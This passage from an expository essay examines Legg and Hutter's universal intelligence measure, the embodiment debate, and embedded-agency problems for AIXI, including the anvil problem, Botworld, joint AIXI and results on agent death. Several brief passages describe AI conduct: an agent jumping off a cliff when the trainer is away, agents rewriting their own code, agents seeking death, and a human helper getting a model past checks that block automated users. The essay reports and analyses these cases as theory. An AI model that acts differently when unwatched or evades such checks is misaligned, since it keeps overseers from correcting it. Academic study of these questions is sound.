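The order of the AIQ scores is some evidence that the formula behaves sensibly in a form that a computer can run. An agent with a high score has learned to exploit many kinds of small regularity without knowing in advance which program it faces. But Legg and Veness judged the order by their own expectations about the agents, and they acknowledge that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct. The comparison with people is a stricter check, because few would expect Q-learning to match a person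 in general intelligence, but these studies have not yet applied it to AIQ.

Legg and Veness also considered a more complex reference machine, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Environments that resemble the physical world would then have short programs and high weights, so the score would depend more on abilities that are useful in those environments. They chose BF for their first tests because a machine with built-in physics would be much harder to build.

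## Does the definition require a body?

Legg and Hutter meant their definition to cover chat-bots as well as robots, so it does not require an agent to have a body. They also chose not to tie intelligence to any particular hardware, such as silicon or biological neurons. Many roboticists, psychologists and philosophers think that intelligence without a body is impossible, or at least very different from ours. Whether their view conflicts with the formula depends on exactly what they are claiming and on how the formula applies to an agent with a body.

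### The body belongs to the environment

When π is the control software of a robot arm, the environment μ includes the arm as well as the objects around it and the task. Unless a programmer has built in knowledge of the arm, the software has to learn that one of its commands bends the elbow, just as it would have to learn the rules of a game. Replacing the gripper with a suction cup would change the environment but not the agent.

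Each such environment combines one body, one world and one task. An agent's value in any environment is at most 1, so the most an environment can add to Υ is its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). If K(μ) is 100 bits, the limit is about 8 × 10^(−31), compared with about 0.001 if K(μ) is ten bits. A hundred bits is a low estimate, because it can store only about 12 letters of ordinary text, and a program for a realistic robot would have to describe its shape, its motors and the physics of everything it touches.

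This limit applies to each environment separately. Infinitely many environments contain something that could count as a body, and some of them may be simple, such as one where the agent moves a marker along a row of squares. All the environments with bodies might together account for a substantial share of the total weight, though nobody can calculate how much. But the measure gives no environment extra weight for including a body, and a body that takes many bits to describe usually lowers the environment's weight.

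Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that uses the same interaction loop, normally treats bodies this way. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook explains that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily counts as outside it. A robot's software can choose which command to send to a motor, but it can't choose how the motor responds. For the same reason, a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs belong to the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's complete control, so something can be outside the agent even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

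In the section *Agents and Environments* of another AI textbook, by contrast, an agent consists of a body and a controller. The body turns stimuli into signals for the controller and turns the controller's commands into actions. Some of the body's actions, such as human reflexes, never pass through the controller.

### One walking robot, two agents

The choice between these conventions can change a machine's score. For example, a robot might have two springy legs and software that swings them alternately, whatever the ground is like. When a foot lands on a bump, the spring in that leg compresses and keeps the robot level, so the software doesn't have to adjust the robot's steps.

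If we draw the boundary at the motor commands, the agent is the software. Its actions are "left" (0) and "right" (1), and its rule is to alternate between them. The legs and the ground are part of the environment.

If we draw the boundary at the feet, the agent is the software, motors and legs together. It observes whether the ground is flat (0) or bumpy (1), and its action is to land with a long leg (0) or a short one (1). Its rule is to output the same number it observes.

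Both agents use the same two signals, so a tester can place either one in environments that have nothing to do with walking. For the second agent, the tester could push up on the feet to send a 1 and then check the length of the leg. In a copying game, the environment tosses a fair coin, shows the result, and gives a reward of 2^(−k) in round *k* if the agent's next action matches it. A version of Legg and Hutter's alternating game rewards each change of action and always shows a 0.

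| | Boundary at the motor commands | Boundary at the feet |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Software | Software, motors and legs |
| Rule | Alternate between 0 and 1 | Copy the observation |
| Value in the copying game | 1/2 | 1 |
| Reward in the alternating game | All that is available | None |

One machine has produced two agents, and each is better than the other at one of the games. Their total scores will also differ, barring a coincidence.

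The boundary also affects how much the robot's actual walking counts. If the robot never falls, the software alone and the software with legs both get full reward for the same walk. But when the boundary is at the motor commands, the legs are part of the environment. If describing them takes 30 extra bits, the walk has about a billion times less weight in the software's score than in the score of the software and legs together.

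A second robot, with stiff legs, could walk equally well if its software detected each bump and used a motor to shorten the leg. If the boundary between agent and environment is at the feet, the two robots follow the same rule, so they are the same agent and have the same score. If the boundary is at the motor commands, only the stiff robot's software responds to the ground. The first robot's springs adjust to the ground instead, but in the formula their contribution counts as an easier environment rather than a more capable agent.

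The same problem arises with learning programs. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can formulate one problem in several ways. If a program processes its observations with a neural network, for example, they can count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take Jiang's results to show that even the best policy can depend on this choice. They argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, citing Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or the surroundings. Their general argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

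Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one boundary between agent and environment over another. A driver's actions could be muscle movements, turns of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres or choices of destination. In practice, researchers set the boundary when they choose the actions, observations and rewards for a task. Anyone who wants to calculate Υ has to make the same choice, as well as choose a reference machine. The formula is still consistent, because moving the boundary changes π, but the question "How intelligent is this robot?" has no single answer in Legg and Hutter's framework.

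In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects more broadly that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective. He represents success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, such as a computer, and f₃ is the world in which the result counts as a success or a failure. The same software can therefore succeed or fail depending on f₂ and f₃. He calls the mistake of judging software alone computational dualism, after Descartes's theory that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body.

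Bennett is right about software, but Υ scores the rule π, which describes behaviour and so corresponds to f₂(f₁), the software as run by particular hardware. His strongest evidence against Υ is Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines, which applies whether or not an agent has a body. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) adds that every choice of body biases a system. In Legg and Hutter's terms, each body produces a different environment, and Υ sums over all the computable ones. This avoids favouring one body by stipulation, but the weights still favour some bodies over others.

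### Why intelligence might need a body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged the idea that intelligence depends mainly on internal models. Many earlier robots mapped their surroundings in detail and planned a route before moving. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which linked sensors to motors without a central map. He argued that the best model of the world is the world itself. A robot that can look at a wall again doesn't need to store the wall's position. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) read Brooks's 1991 paper as saying that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models merely make it more practical.

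Legg and Hutter could accept a robot like this, because their formula doesn't require an agent to have an internal model. But many environments in the sum don't let an agent recheck information it has already seen. If two junctions look identical but require opposite turns, an agent that responds only to what it currently sees will get one of them wrong. Brooks's approach works best in a world that keeps most of the relevant information in view.

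Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, traces the debate about bodies to Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. Turing imagined replacing every part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. A very large computer would control the body from a distance. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He suggested instead studying what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, in games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Brooks thinks these suggestions set much of the early direction of AI.

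Turing's remark gives limited support to the view that intelligence requires a body. If building an artificial person is a sure way to get intelligence, then a body and a suitable brain are enough together, but a brain alone might also be enough. Turing's robot also fits the interaction loop well, since its computer would exchange signals with a separate body. Brooks also takes from Turing's paper the idea that people learn largely from the culture around them. He regards interaction with people as a basis for intelligence and considers social robots a way to study it.

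Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard argue more specifically in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006) that a body's shape and materials can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do, as the springs do in the walking robot. Some two-legged machines can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer. A brain that evolved in such a body would have less to calculate, so an account of the brain alone would leave out part of how the animal solves its problems.

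This shows that bodies can save effort, but not that they are indispensable, since the stiff-legged robot does the same job with software. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) questions the underlying distinction by treating both the brain and the body as computing. It argues that digital, analog and quantum computers can in principle perform the same computations, though each may contribute differently to intelligence. If this is right, a body may do its share more efficiently or quickly than a brain could, without doing anything that only a body can do.

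A different argument, about meaning, draws on what Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would look up one unfamiliar symbol and find only others. To understand any of them, the person would need to link some symbols to things outside the dictionary. Many supporters of embodiment think that seeing, touching and moving provide this link.

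Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The impersonation fails when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered the objects the words refer to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that meaning here is the relation between what people say and what they intend to communicate. It also describes Yildirim and Paul's more moderate view that language models have "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that support useful predictions without the grounded concepts people have.

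The last argument is about goals. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* defines embodiment as both an organism's physical form and its dependence on its environment. A living thing has to maintain itself, so what happens around it matters to it, whereas a chess program has nothing at stake in a game. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela went further and described living itself as a process of cognition. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that rationality depends on the regulation of the body.

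A robot body would not be enough to meet this standard. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The penalty makes the software avoid draining the battery, but only because a designer chose the number. Rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula also come from outside the agent. The formula's sum can include environments that reward survival, but survival is then only one of infinitely many goals.

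Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, treats bodily limits, the energy needed to stay alive, and the constant link between sensing and movement as part of general intelligence, even though he starts from a version of Legg and Hutter's definition. He counts a property as necessary only if a system without it would fail in some significant class of domains. By this standard, Υ does not make a body necessary, because any agent with the right signals can act in any environment, and any environment that requires a body includes one. Bakshi acknowledges that human intelligence is the only available example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to separate what every general intelligence needs from what people happen to have.

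### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence requires grounding but deny that grounding requires a body. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, and grounding as consistent, causal links between symbols and things outside them. Those things can be digital, so a file name could be grounded in a file that an agent can open, change and delete.

One paper examines five definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and concludes that an agent satisfies all five if it has motivation, predicts well, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. It then argues that an agent could have each of these properties without a body.

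Motivation requires an agent to rank some situations above others. A program that only models patterns in symbols has no such ranking, so Ma and Narayanan think an agent's values must come from grounding, though not necessarily from a need to stay alive. They see survival as a difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated and changing environment, and they think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could demand as much intelligence. The fact that all known intelligent agents are living organisms doesn't prove that every possible one must be.

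This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only survival can give rise to intelligence, but not to the claim that a real goal must matter to the agent. Ma and Narayanan reject that requirement from the start, saying that a computer program that cares about nothing could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Legg and Hutter would agree, but someone who thinks caring is part of intelligence has no reason to accept their premise.

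Ma and Narayanan argue that prediction requires neither a body nor grounding. They cite language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text and can now imitate people well enough to pass a Turing test.

Understanding cause and effect requires interaction. A program that only reads weather reports might learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but opening an umbrella on a dry day would help it find out whether umbrellas make streets wet. Ma and Narayanan say that an agent needs to act, observe the result and act again, in an environment with consistent rules. A computer system can provide such rules. They cite language models that perform better when they can use software tools and observe the results.

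Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to improve, but not a body. A language model can learn from people's ratings of its answers, and programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error.

Ma and Narayanan combine the four properties in a thought experiment. A language model on a server browses the internet, uses files as memory and writes its own tools. Someone tells it to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns, and expand whatever works best. A cooperative human transfers the money, verifies accounts and gets past checks that block automated users, but all the ideas must come from the model.

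The helper makes this a less clear example of intelligence without a body. The agent has no body, but it can use the helper's to act in the physical world. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the helper is part of the environment, just as a robot's legs are, so using the helper well still counts toward the agent's intelligence. Ma and Narayanan also assume that computing power and energy are almost free, which removes the kind of constraint that Bakshi considers essential.

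Ma and Narayanan make a stronger case that intelligence doesn't require a body than that it requires grounding. To show that a body is unnecessary, they need to show that the four properties are enough for intelligence and that an agent without a body could have all four. Their examples make this plausible, but most come from separate systems, so they don't prove that one agent could combine the properties. To show that grounding is necessary, they would also have to show that every intelligent agent needs at least one of the three properties that depend on it. They say that prediction alone can't satisfy any of the five definitions, but this doesn't rule out that an agent could achieve the same performance in some other way.

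Υ doesn't settle whether grounding is necessary either. Every agent in the interaction loop receives observations and rewards from its environment, which provides much of what Ma and Narayanan call grounding. But a giant look-up table receives them too, and it can score almost as high as AIXI. If grounding also requires the agent to represent things in a particular way, it is a condition on the agent's inner workings, which Υ doesn't measure.

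Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can provide grounding. They cite Bender and Koller, who argue that it cannot, and other researchers who think language models can connect words to the world without senses. Part of the evidence for the second view is that some models have developed internal representations of space and time. Either answer is compatible with Ma and Narayanan's conclusion, because an agent without a body can receive both text and external feedback.

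One objection to Ma and Narayanan's argument is that computers are physical objects, so every program already has a body. They reply that the same program gives the same result on different hardware. That is true, but speed and energy use vary with the hardware, and they can determine whether a program succeeds when its environment changes while it computes.

Another objection is that digital signals carry too little information to replace the physical world. Ma and Narayanan point out that samples can capture a continuous signal completely if they are frequent enough, and that human senses have limited resolution anyway. They regard the remaining gap as a practical problem. But they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build.

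They also consider physical intuition, such as a sense of how objects fall. They say that an agent that operates entirely in a digital environment may not need it, and that AI systems have learned some physical concepts from images alone. But they concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

### Four claims about bodies

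Arguments about embodiment often combine four claims. A body might be necessary for any intelligence at all, for developing intelligence, for human-like intelligence, or for physical skill. Only the first claim contradicts Legg and Hutter's definition.

A chat-bot with no body has a positive Υ if it earns any reward in any environment, and AIXI, which also has no body, has the highest score. Someone who thinks all intelligence requires a body must reject the definition, perhaps because it ignores meaning or because its goals come from outside the agent. The formula isn't evidence against this position, since Legg and Hutter built it to include bodiless agents. Ma and Narayanan's argument against requiring a body is partly independent of the formula, but their four properties come from definitions that mostly describe what an agent can do. If "body" just means physical hardware, every real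 agent has one, and the claim that intelligence requires a body no longer excludes chat-bots.

The formula is compatible with the claim that intelligence can develop only in a body, because Υ scores an agent's rule regardless of where it came from. Suppose software learned everything it knows while controlling a robot, and an engineer then copied it to a computer without limbs. If the copy responds to every history as the original did, it has the same Υ. So a body could be essential for training but unnecessary afterwards. Whether it is essential for training is an empirical question, and the record of AI systems trained with and without robots is better evidence than any definition.

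Human-like intelligence is more closely tied to the human body. Bakshi cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience through metaphor, as when we speak of grasping an idea. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) concludes that we have to consider embodiment to understand human intelligence, and that a chat-bot's intelligence would differ from ours. But it argues that a general notion of intelligence should allow for different bodies or none, which fits Legg and Hutter's aim. They mention a more demanding version of the Turing test, Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a machine to match people's physical abilities as well as their conversation. Their complaint that the original Turing test measures humanness applies to this version too.

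Physical skill requires a body of some kind, and Hans Moravec observed that chess and mathematics are much easier for computers than grasping objects. The formula treats the body as part of the environment, and an agent can learn to control it. But doing so adds very little to the agent's score, because an environment with a realistic body has so little weight. The reference machine with built-in physics that Legg and Veness considered would give such an environment more weight, but its designer would have to decide in advance that skill in a world like ours deserves it.

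## What goes wrong when the agent is part of its world?

Moving the agent-environment boundary from a robot's motor commands to its feet changes which agent is being scored. But wherever the boundary is drawn, the computation that chooses the actions stays outside the environment μ, so nothing in μ can read, slow, alter or destroy it. With a real computer, an engineer can inspect its memory, a hot room can slow its processor, a stray particle can flip a bit, and a falling object can smash it.

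### A player outside the game

The interaction loop protects the agent from its environment because the agent's policy π is a fixed rule, and the environment receives only the agent's actions, waits for each one and always responds. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating them.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same comparison with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like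 Alexei dualistic, and AIXI is their main example. A program can compute each of AIXI's environments but not AIXI itself, so AIXI has computing power that its environments lack.

Emmy's size matters because an exact model of her world would have to include the brain doing the modelling. Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is among the candidates. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions remain good without this assumption. If some computable predictor starts with a weight of 2^(−100), AIXI's total surprise exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits. But AIXI's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and the known guarantees about its actions no longer apply.

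### What AIXI can't foresee

AIXI chooses its actions by the equation for V*, which treats only observations and rewards as uncertain, not AIXI's own later actions. The equation assumes that after every possible history, AIXI will have a complete and accurate record of that history and will take the best action available. Evidence can't weaken this assumption, because the assumption is part of the equation rather than one of the hypotheses.

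Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have argued that AIXI would therefore fail in several ways if someone built it.

They say that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation is a physical process. Each hypothesis is a program for the rest of the world that takes AIXI's actions as input. Such a program can describe a computer that behaves roughly like AIXI, but it can't contain AIXI itself. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has the same limitation. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take up to *t* steps per cycle, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle itself. With *l* at 1,000, that is more than 10^300 times the limit.

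AIXI also can't foresee that damage to its hardware would stop it from choosing further actions. If an anvil is about to fall on its chip, AIXI can predict what its camera will show as the anvil lands. But its equation assumes that AIXI will choose the best action in every later cycle, as if the chip were still working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, named this the anvil problem.

For the same reason, AIXI can't value rewriting itself to plan better. A better planning routine would improve its later actions, but the equation already assumes those actions will be the best possible. AIXI could value changing its code only as an ordinary event in the world, for example if someone paid for the change.

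### Five moves in Botworld

Nate Soares of MIRI turned this last failure into a game that a very simple program can win and AIXItl can't. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots move around and carry things. Each robot's program runs on numbered memory slots called registers. The registers are part of the simulated world, so other robots can read them.

The grid for this game has two cells. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that stop Rob from taking the cargo by force. After five moves, Rob's player scores the value of everything held by robots in the home cell.

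Omega is willing to swap its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has already committed to the trade. Omega reads Rob's first eight registers, numbered 0 to 7, rather than simulating Rob's program, which may be enormous. Register 4 must contain the command to drop the cargo. Registers 5 to 7 must contain a short program that waits for the next move, issues that command, and waits again. After that, Rob can run any code. Omega may turn down some honest robots this way, but a dishonest one can't fool it.

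Rob wins the $100 with these moves:

1. Rob moves right, into Omega's cell.
2. Rob sets up its registers and waits while Omega inspects them.
3. Rob drops its $1 cargo, and Omega drops its $100 cargo.
4. Rob picks up the $100 cargo.
5. Rob moves left and is home.

Soares wrote a small program that makes these moves. It learns nothing and would be useless in any other game.

Now suppose that AIXItl runs on Rob's registers instead. Soares lets it play the game repeatedly and keep its memory between rounds. Its reward is the value of the cargo in the home cell if Rob finishes there, and zero otherwise. Rob can read Omega's code, so AIXItl can learn what Omega requires. But AIXItl's actions go only to the output register. The other registers hold AIXItl's program and data, which it can't rearrange, so Omega never finds the commitment. However long AIXItl trains, the best it can do is finish at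 home with its own $1.

Few real trading partners would make such a demand, so Soares describes a second game in which nobody reads any code. Rob and Omega each get 2 points if both cooperate. If Omega cooperates, Rob can instead exploit it and get 3 while Omega gets 0, but finding out how takes a long computation. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Long computations produce heat, and Omega defects whenever Rob warms up. A robot that could pause its calculations would stay cool and get 2. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every move, so it always gets 1.

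The second game depends on Omega never changing its rule. As one commenter noted, if a robot is always hot, its temperature reveals nothing, so an Omega that could adapt might do better by cooperating with it.

### Changing the wiring

Other commenters replied that Soares had blamed AIXItl for a fault in the robot. Any robot that runs AIXItl also needs a router to turn the program's output into actions, and a bad router can make any program fail. If the router could not produce "move right", for example, even a perfect player would lose. Soares's router connects AIXItl to a single register.

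One commenter described a router that would let AIXItl win. AIXItl observes the contents of the robot's registers, and its action is a complete new program for the robot. The router saves a copy of AIXItl, runs the new program until it finishes, and then reloads AIXItl from the copy. The new program must be written in a language in which every program eventually stops, and it can't touch the copy. Omega checks only eight registers, so the copy can sit in the others. Committing to the trade is then an ordinary action, and AIXItl can learn from experience that committing earns $100.

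Soares had considered connecting the output directly to AIXItl's own code, but objected that the robot would then be AIXItl only on its first move. Afterwards it would run whatever code it had written, and theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to it, such as the one that its predictions improve with more data. Several commenters added that an untrained agent would probably wreck its code before it learned anything. Saving a copy avoids both problems as long as the copy is safe, but the commenter who proposed this admitted that the environment might interfere with the copy, and that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die.

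AIXItl loses because the contents of its registers affect the world but are not among its actions, so the commenters are right that the game doesn't expose a weakness in how it chooses among its actions. A new router can fix this for any effect the designer has thought of. But a computer also gives off heat, draws power, emits radio noise and takes time, and the designer would have to turn each of these into an action in advance. One commenter observed that people can't rewrite their brains at will either. Soares replied that this is no reason to accept the same limitation in an ideal agent.

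### Learning about the anvil

There is a separate dispute about whether experience could teach AIXI to protect itself. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that experience could not do this reliably. He writes it as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

Xia suggests giving AIXI a sensor to scan its own transistors. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings, but would still calculate its future actions as if its memory could never be corrupted.

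Xia then proposes having a trainer watch AIXI and lower its reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI only what its trainers think is dangerous, not the threats they have overlooked. AIXI may also notice that punishment comes only when the trainer's hand is near the button, and try jumping off the cliff when the trainer is away. Small punishments also don't teach it about permanent loss, so it might jump to check whether there is a large reward at the bottom. To prevent this, the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn.

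Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's posts, and one answered an earlier version of his argument. This specialist sees no real difference between death and an endless "black" observation with the lowest reward, which AIXI's hypotheses can include. AIXI might drop the anvil before it learned that anvils are harmful, but so might any learner, and people protect their children until the children know better. AIXI can also represent some damage easily. If a fault after cycle 718 gives one action the effect of another, AIXI just faces a different computable environment.

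The disagreement is about how much weight AIXI gives to the right hypothesis before the anvil falls. Suppose one program predicts everything AIXI has seen so far and then more of the same, while another makes the same predictions until an anvil lands and then outputs black forever. No experience before the anvil lands can change the ratio of their weights, because both programs predict it equally well. If the exception for anvils makes the second program 30 bits longer, it has about a billionth of the first one's weight. Xia points out that the end of some patterns can be predicted from the patterns themselves, since 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 suggests 2, 0, 0, 0. Bensinger replies that an agent's whole experience up to the edge of a cliff is unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

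But the exception may not need extra bits. If a program simulates the room, the camera and its wire, a crushed camera sends no picture, and the program would need an extra rule to keep the picture going. If AIXI has already watched other equipment break, such a program may well be its leading hypothesis. The specialist therefore has the better argument about cameras and motors.

Damage to AIXI's memory or calculations is harder to represent. As another commenter pointed out, a program can stop responding to AIXI's actions and let a different controller take over the robot. But that controller has to be computable, so it can't be exactly AIXI with a fault. AIXI would also have to give such programs substantial weight before any damage occurred. Nobody has calculated these weights, which depend on the reference machine.

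Bensinger would prefer an agent with "bridge hypotheses", guesses about which physical process in the world produces the agent's own experience. He acknowledges that the idea is still informal and that nobody has shown it would work better.

### When an action becomes evidence

An agent that understands itself as part of the world may be able to predict what it will do. This creates a problem, because it then has to reason about options it knows it won't take. AIXI avoids this by treating its next action as a free choice.

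Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program. It searches for a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise.

If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the $5. A proof of the statement would make the agent take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can prove all this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it. Agents that use probabilities have a similar difficulty, because calculating the expected reward from an action with probability zero requires dividing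 by zero.

MIRI's arguments about AIXI were mostly informal. Cole Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and didn't find one, so he and Hutter studied the question themselves. They put AIXI inside its world in the most direct way, by letting it predict its own actions together with its observations and rewards. They called this agent joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a rule for the whole history, including the agent's actions. Joint AIXI never divides by zero, because it gives every finite history some positive probability.

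Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it has two hypotheses of equal weight. In one, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and a prize follows. In the other, the agent presses it with probability 0.1 and no prize follows. When ordinary AIXI considers pressing the button, its weights stay equal, so it expects the prize with probability 0.5. Joint AIXI shifts weight to the first hypothesis, because a press is much more likely under it, and so expects the prize with probability 0.9.

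Wyeth and Hutter then tested joint AIXI's predictions on about the simplest environment possible. It has two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward equal to the latest action. They adapted an earlier result about predicting selected digits of a sequence to prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. The probability it gives to the correct reward repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, then after 50 such lapses its probability for the whole series of correct rewards is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. As the lapses continue, this probability goes to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same series never falls below a fixed positive number.

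Normalising Joint AIXI's probabilities restores learning in this case. Its probabilities for the next reward can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses may stop without producing anything. Normalising divides each probability by their total, so if the correct reward has a probability of 0.6 and the other reward has none, the normalised probabilities are 1 and 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version learns any deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever actions the agent takes. This implies that the lapses in the copying environment come almost entirely from missing probability, not from confidence in the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably fails for environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

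The failure is also a worst case. Wyeth and Hutter assumed that an adversary picks the actions, because joint AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses and they could prove little about what it would actually do. The harmful sequence has to be uncomputable. An agent that always chose 1, the best policy in the copying environment, would produce a computable history and learn the rule. Joint AIXI might never choose a harmful sequence, and nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. The theorem shows that joint AIXI loses a guarantee that ordinary AIXI has for every sequence of actions, which is much less than a proof that AIXI fails when embedded. (Reflective oracles, a device that can make an agent one of its own hypotheses, remove the need to assume an adversary.)

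Joint AIXI is also only partly inside its world. It can consider that a physical process produces its actions, but it plans as if it will always choose the best action later, and its calculations take no time or energy.

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability in ordinary AIXI's hypotheses as the chance that the agent will die. An agent's rule needs a new observation and reward before it can produce another action. If the environment ν stops sending them, the agent never acts again. The probability of death after history *h* and action *a* is therefore

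L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

AIXI's hypotheses include environments that may stop in this way, at least in the larger class that Hutter and his colleagues now use. So Bensinger is wrong that AIXI must treat death as impossible. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward acts as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. This supports the specialist who saw no real difference between dying and receiving a constant signal forever, provided the reward is zero.

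Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but it can when death always has a value of zero. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either die now or live for ten more cycles with a reward of 0.3 in each. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −7, but dying is still worth 0 because a dead agent receives no rewards, so the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and some other action has positive value, and that it seeks certain death if all rewards are negative.

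AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, but it can only collect evidence that the environment is safe, because it can't learn anything after it dies. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and another hypothesis is identical except that it is safe. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the weight of the true environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9, so after 44 cycles the ratio has fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows goes to zero, however dangerous that path is.

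AIXI can still assign a high probability of death to actions it hasn't taken, such as dropping an anvil on itself, if its starting weights or other experience suggest it. But it will become overconfident about any risk it takes regularly and happens to survive. This interpretation also covers only the complete end of the interaction, not cases where an agent's memory is damaged but it continues to act.

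### AIXI's failures and the measure's

Most of these are failures of AIXI, not of Υ. AIXI's equation takes its future choices for granted, and AIXI grows more confident in its own survival because of how it updates its weights. Other agents need not share either feature. Υ also doesn't require an agent to be larger than its environment, since it assigns a score to small programs too.

Yet Υ counts only environments in which AIXI is right to take its future choices for granted, so it never loses reward by doing so. The environments in E can include a simulated robot that breaks, and an agent that lets this happen may lose reward, but nothing in the environment can damage the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. An agent therefore gets no credit for keeping its processor cool, protecting its memory or finding a faster computer. These limits come from the measure, so choosing a different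 agent as the ideal wouldn't remove them.

In Botworld, the measure doesn't define a value, because V(π, μ) depends on an agent's rule, while Omega responds to the code that carries out the rule. Two programs could produce the same action after every possible history but store their instructions in different registers. Omega would trade with one and refuse the other, so the same π would earn $100 in one case and at most $1 in the other. A tester could get a single value by counting the registers' contents as part of the agent's action, but this would move the boundary between agent and environment and define a new agent. Soares concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't apply directly to embodied agents, and he considers it especially hard to adapt to situations where an agent has to modify itself.

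## Can the measure be rebuilt for an agent inside its world?

Several researchers have tried to rebuild the measure for an agent inside its world. The more conservative proposals keep Legg and Hutter's interaction loop and change what the agent can believe about itself and others. The more radical ones drop the loop and replace Υ with a different measure.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

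AIXI can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, because each of its hypotheses is a program and no program computes AIXI. Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. An agent can learn to predict other players if it initially gives some weight to the policies they actually follow. But the other players are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs, so every player has to consider those responses possible.

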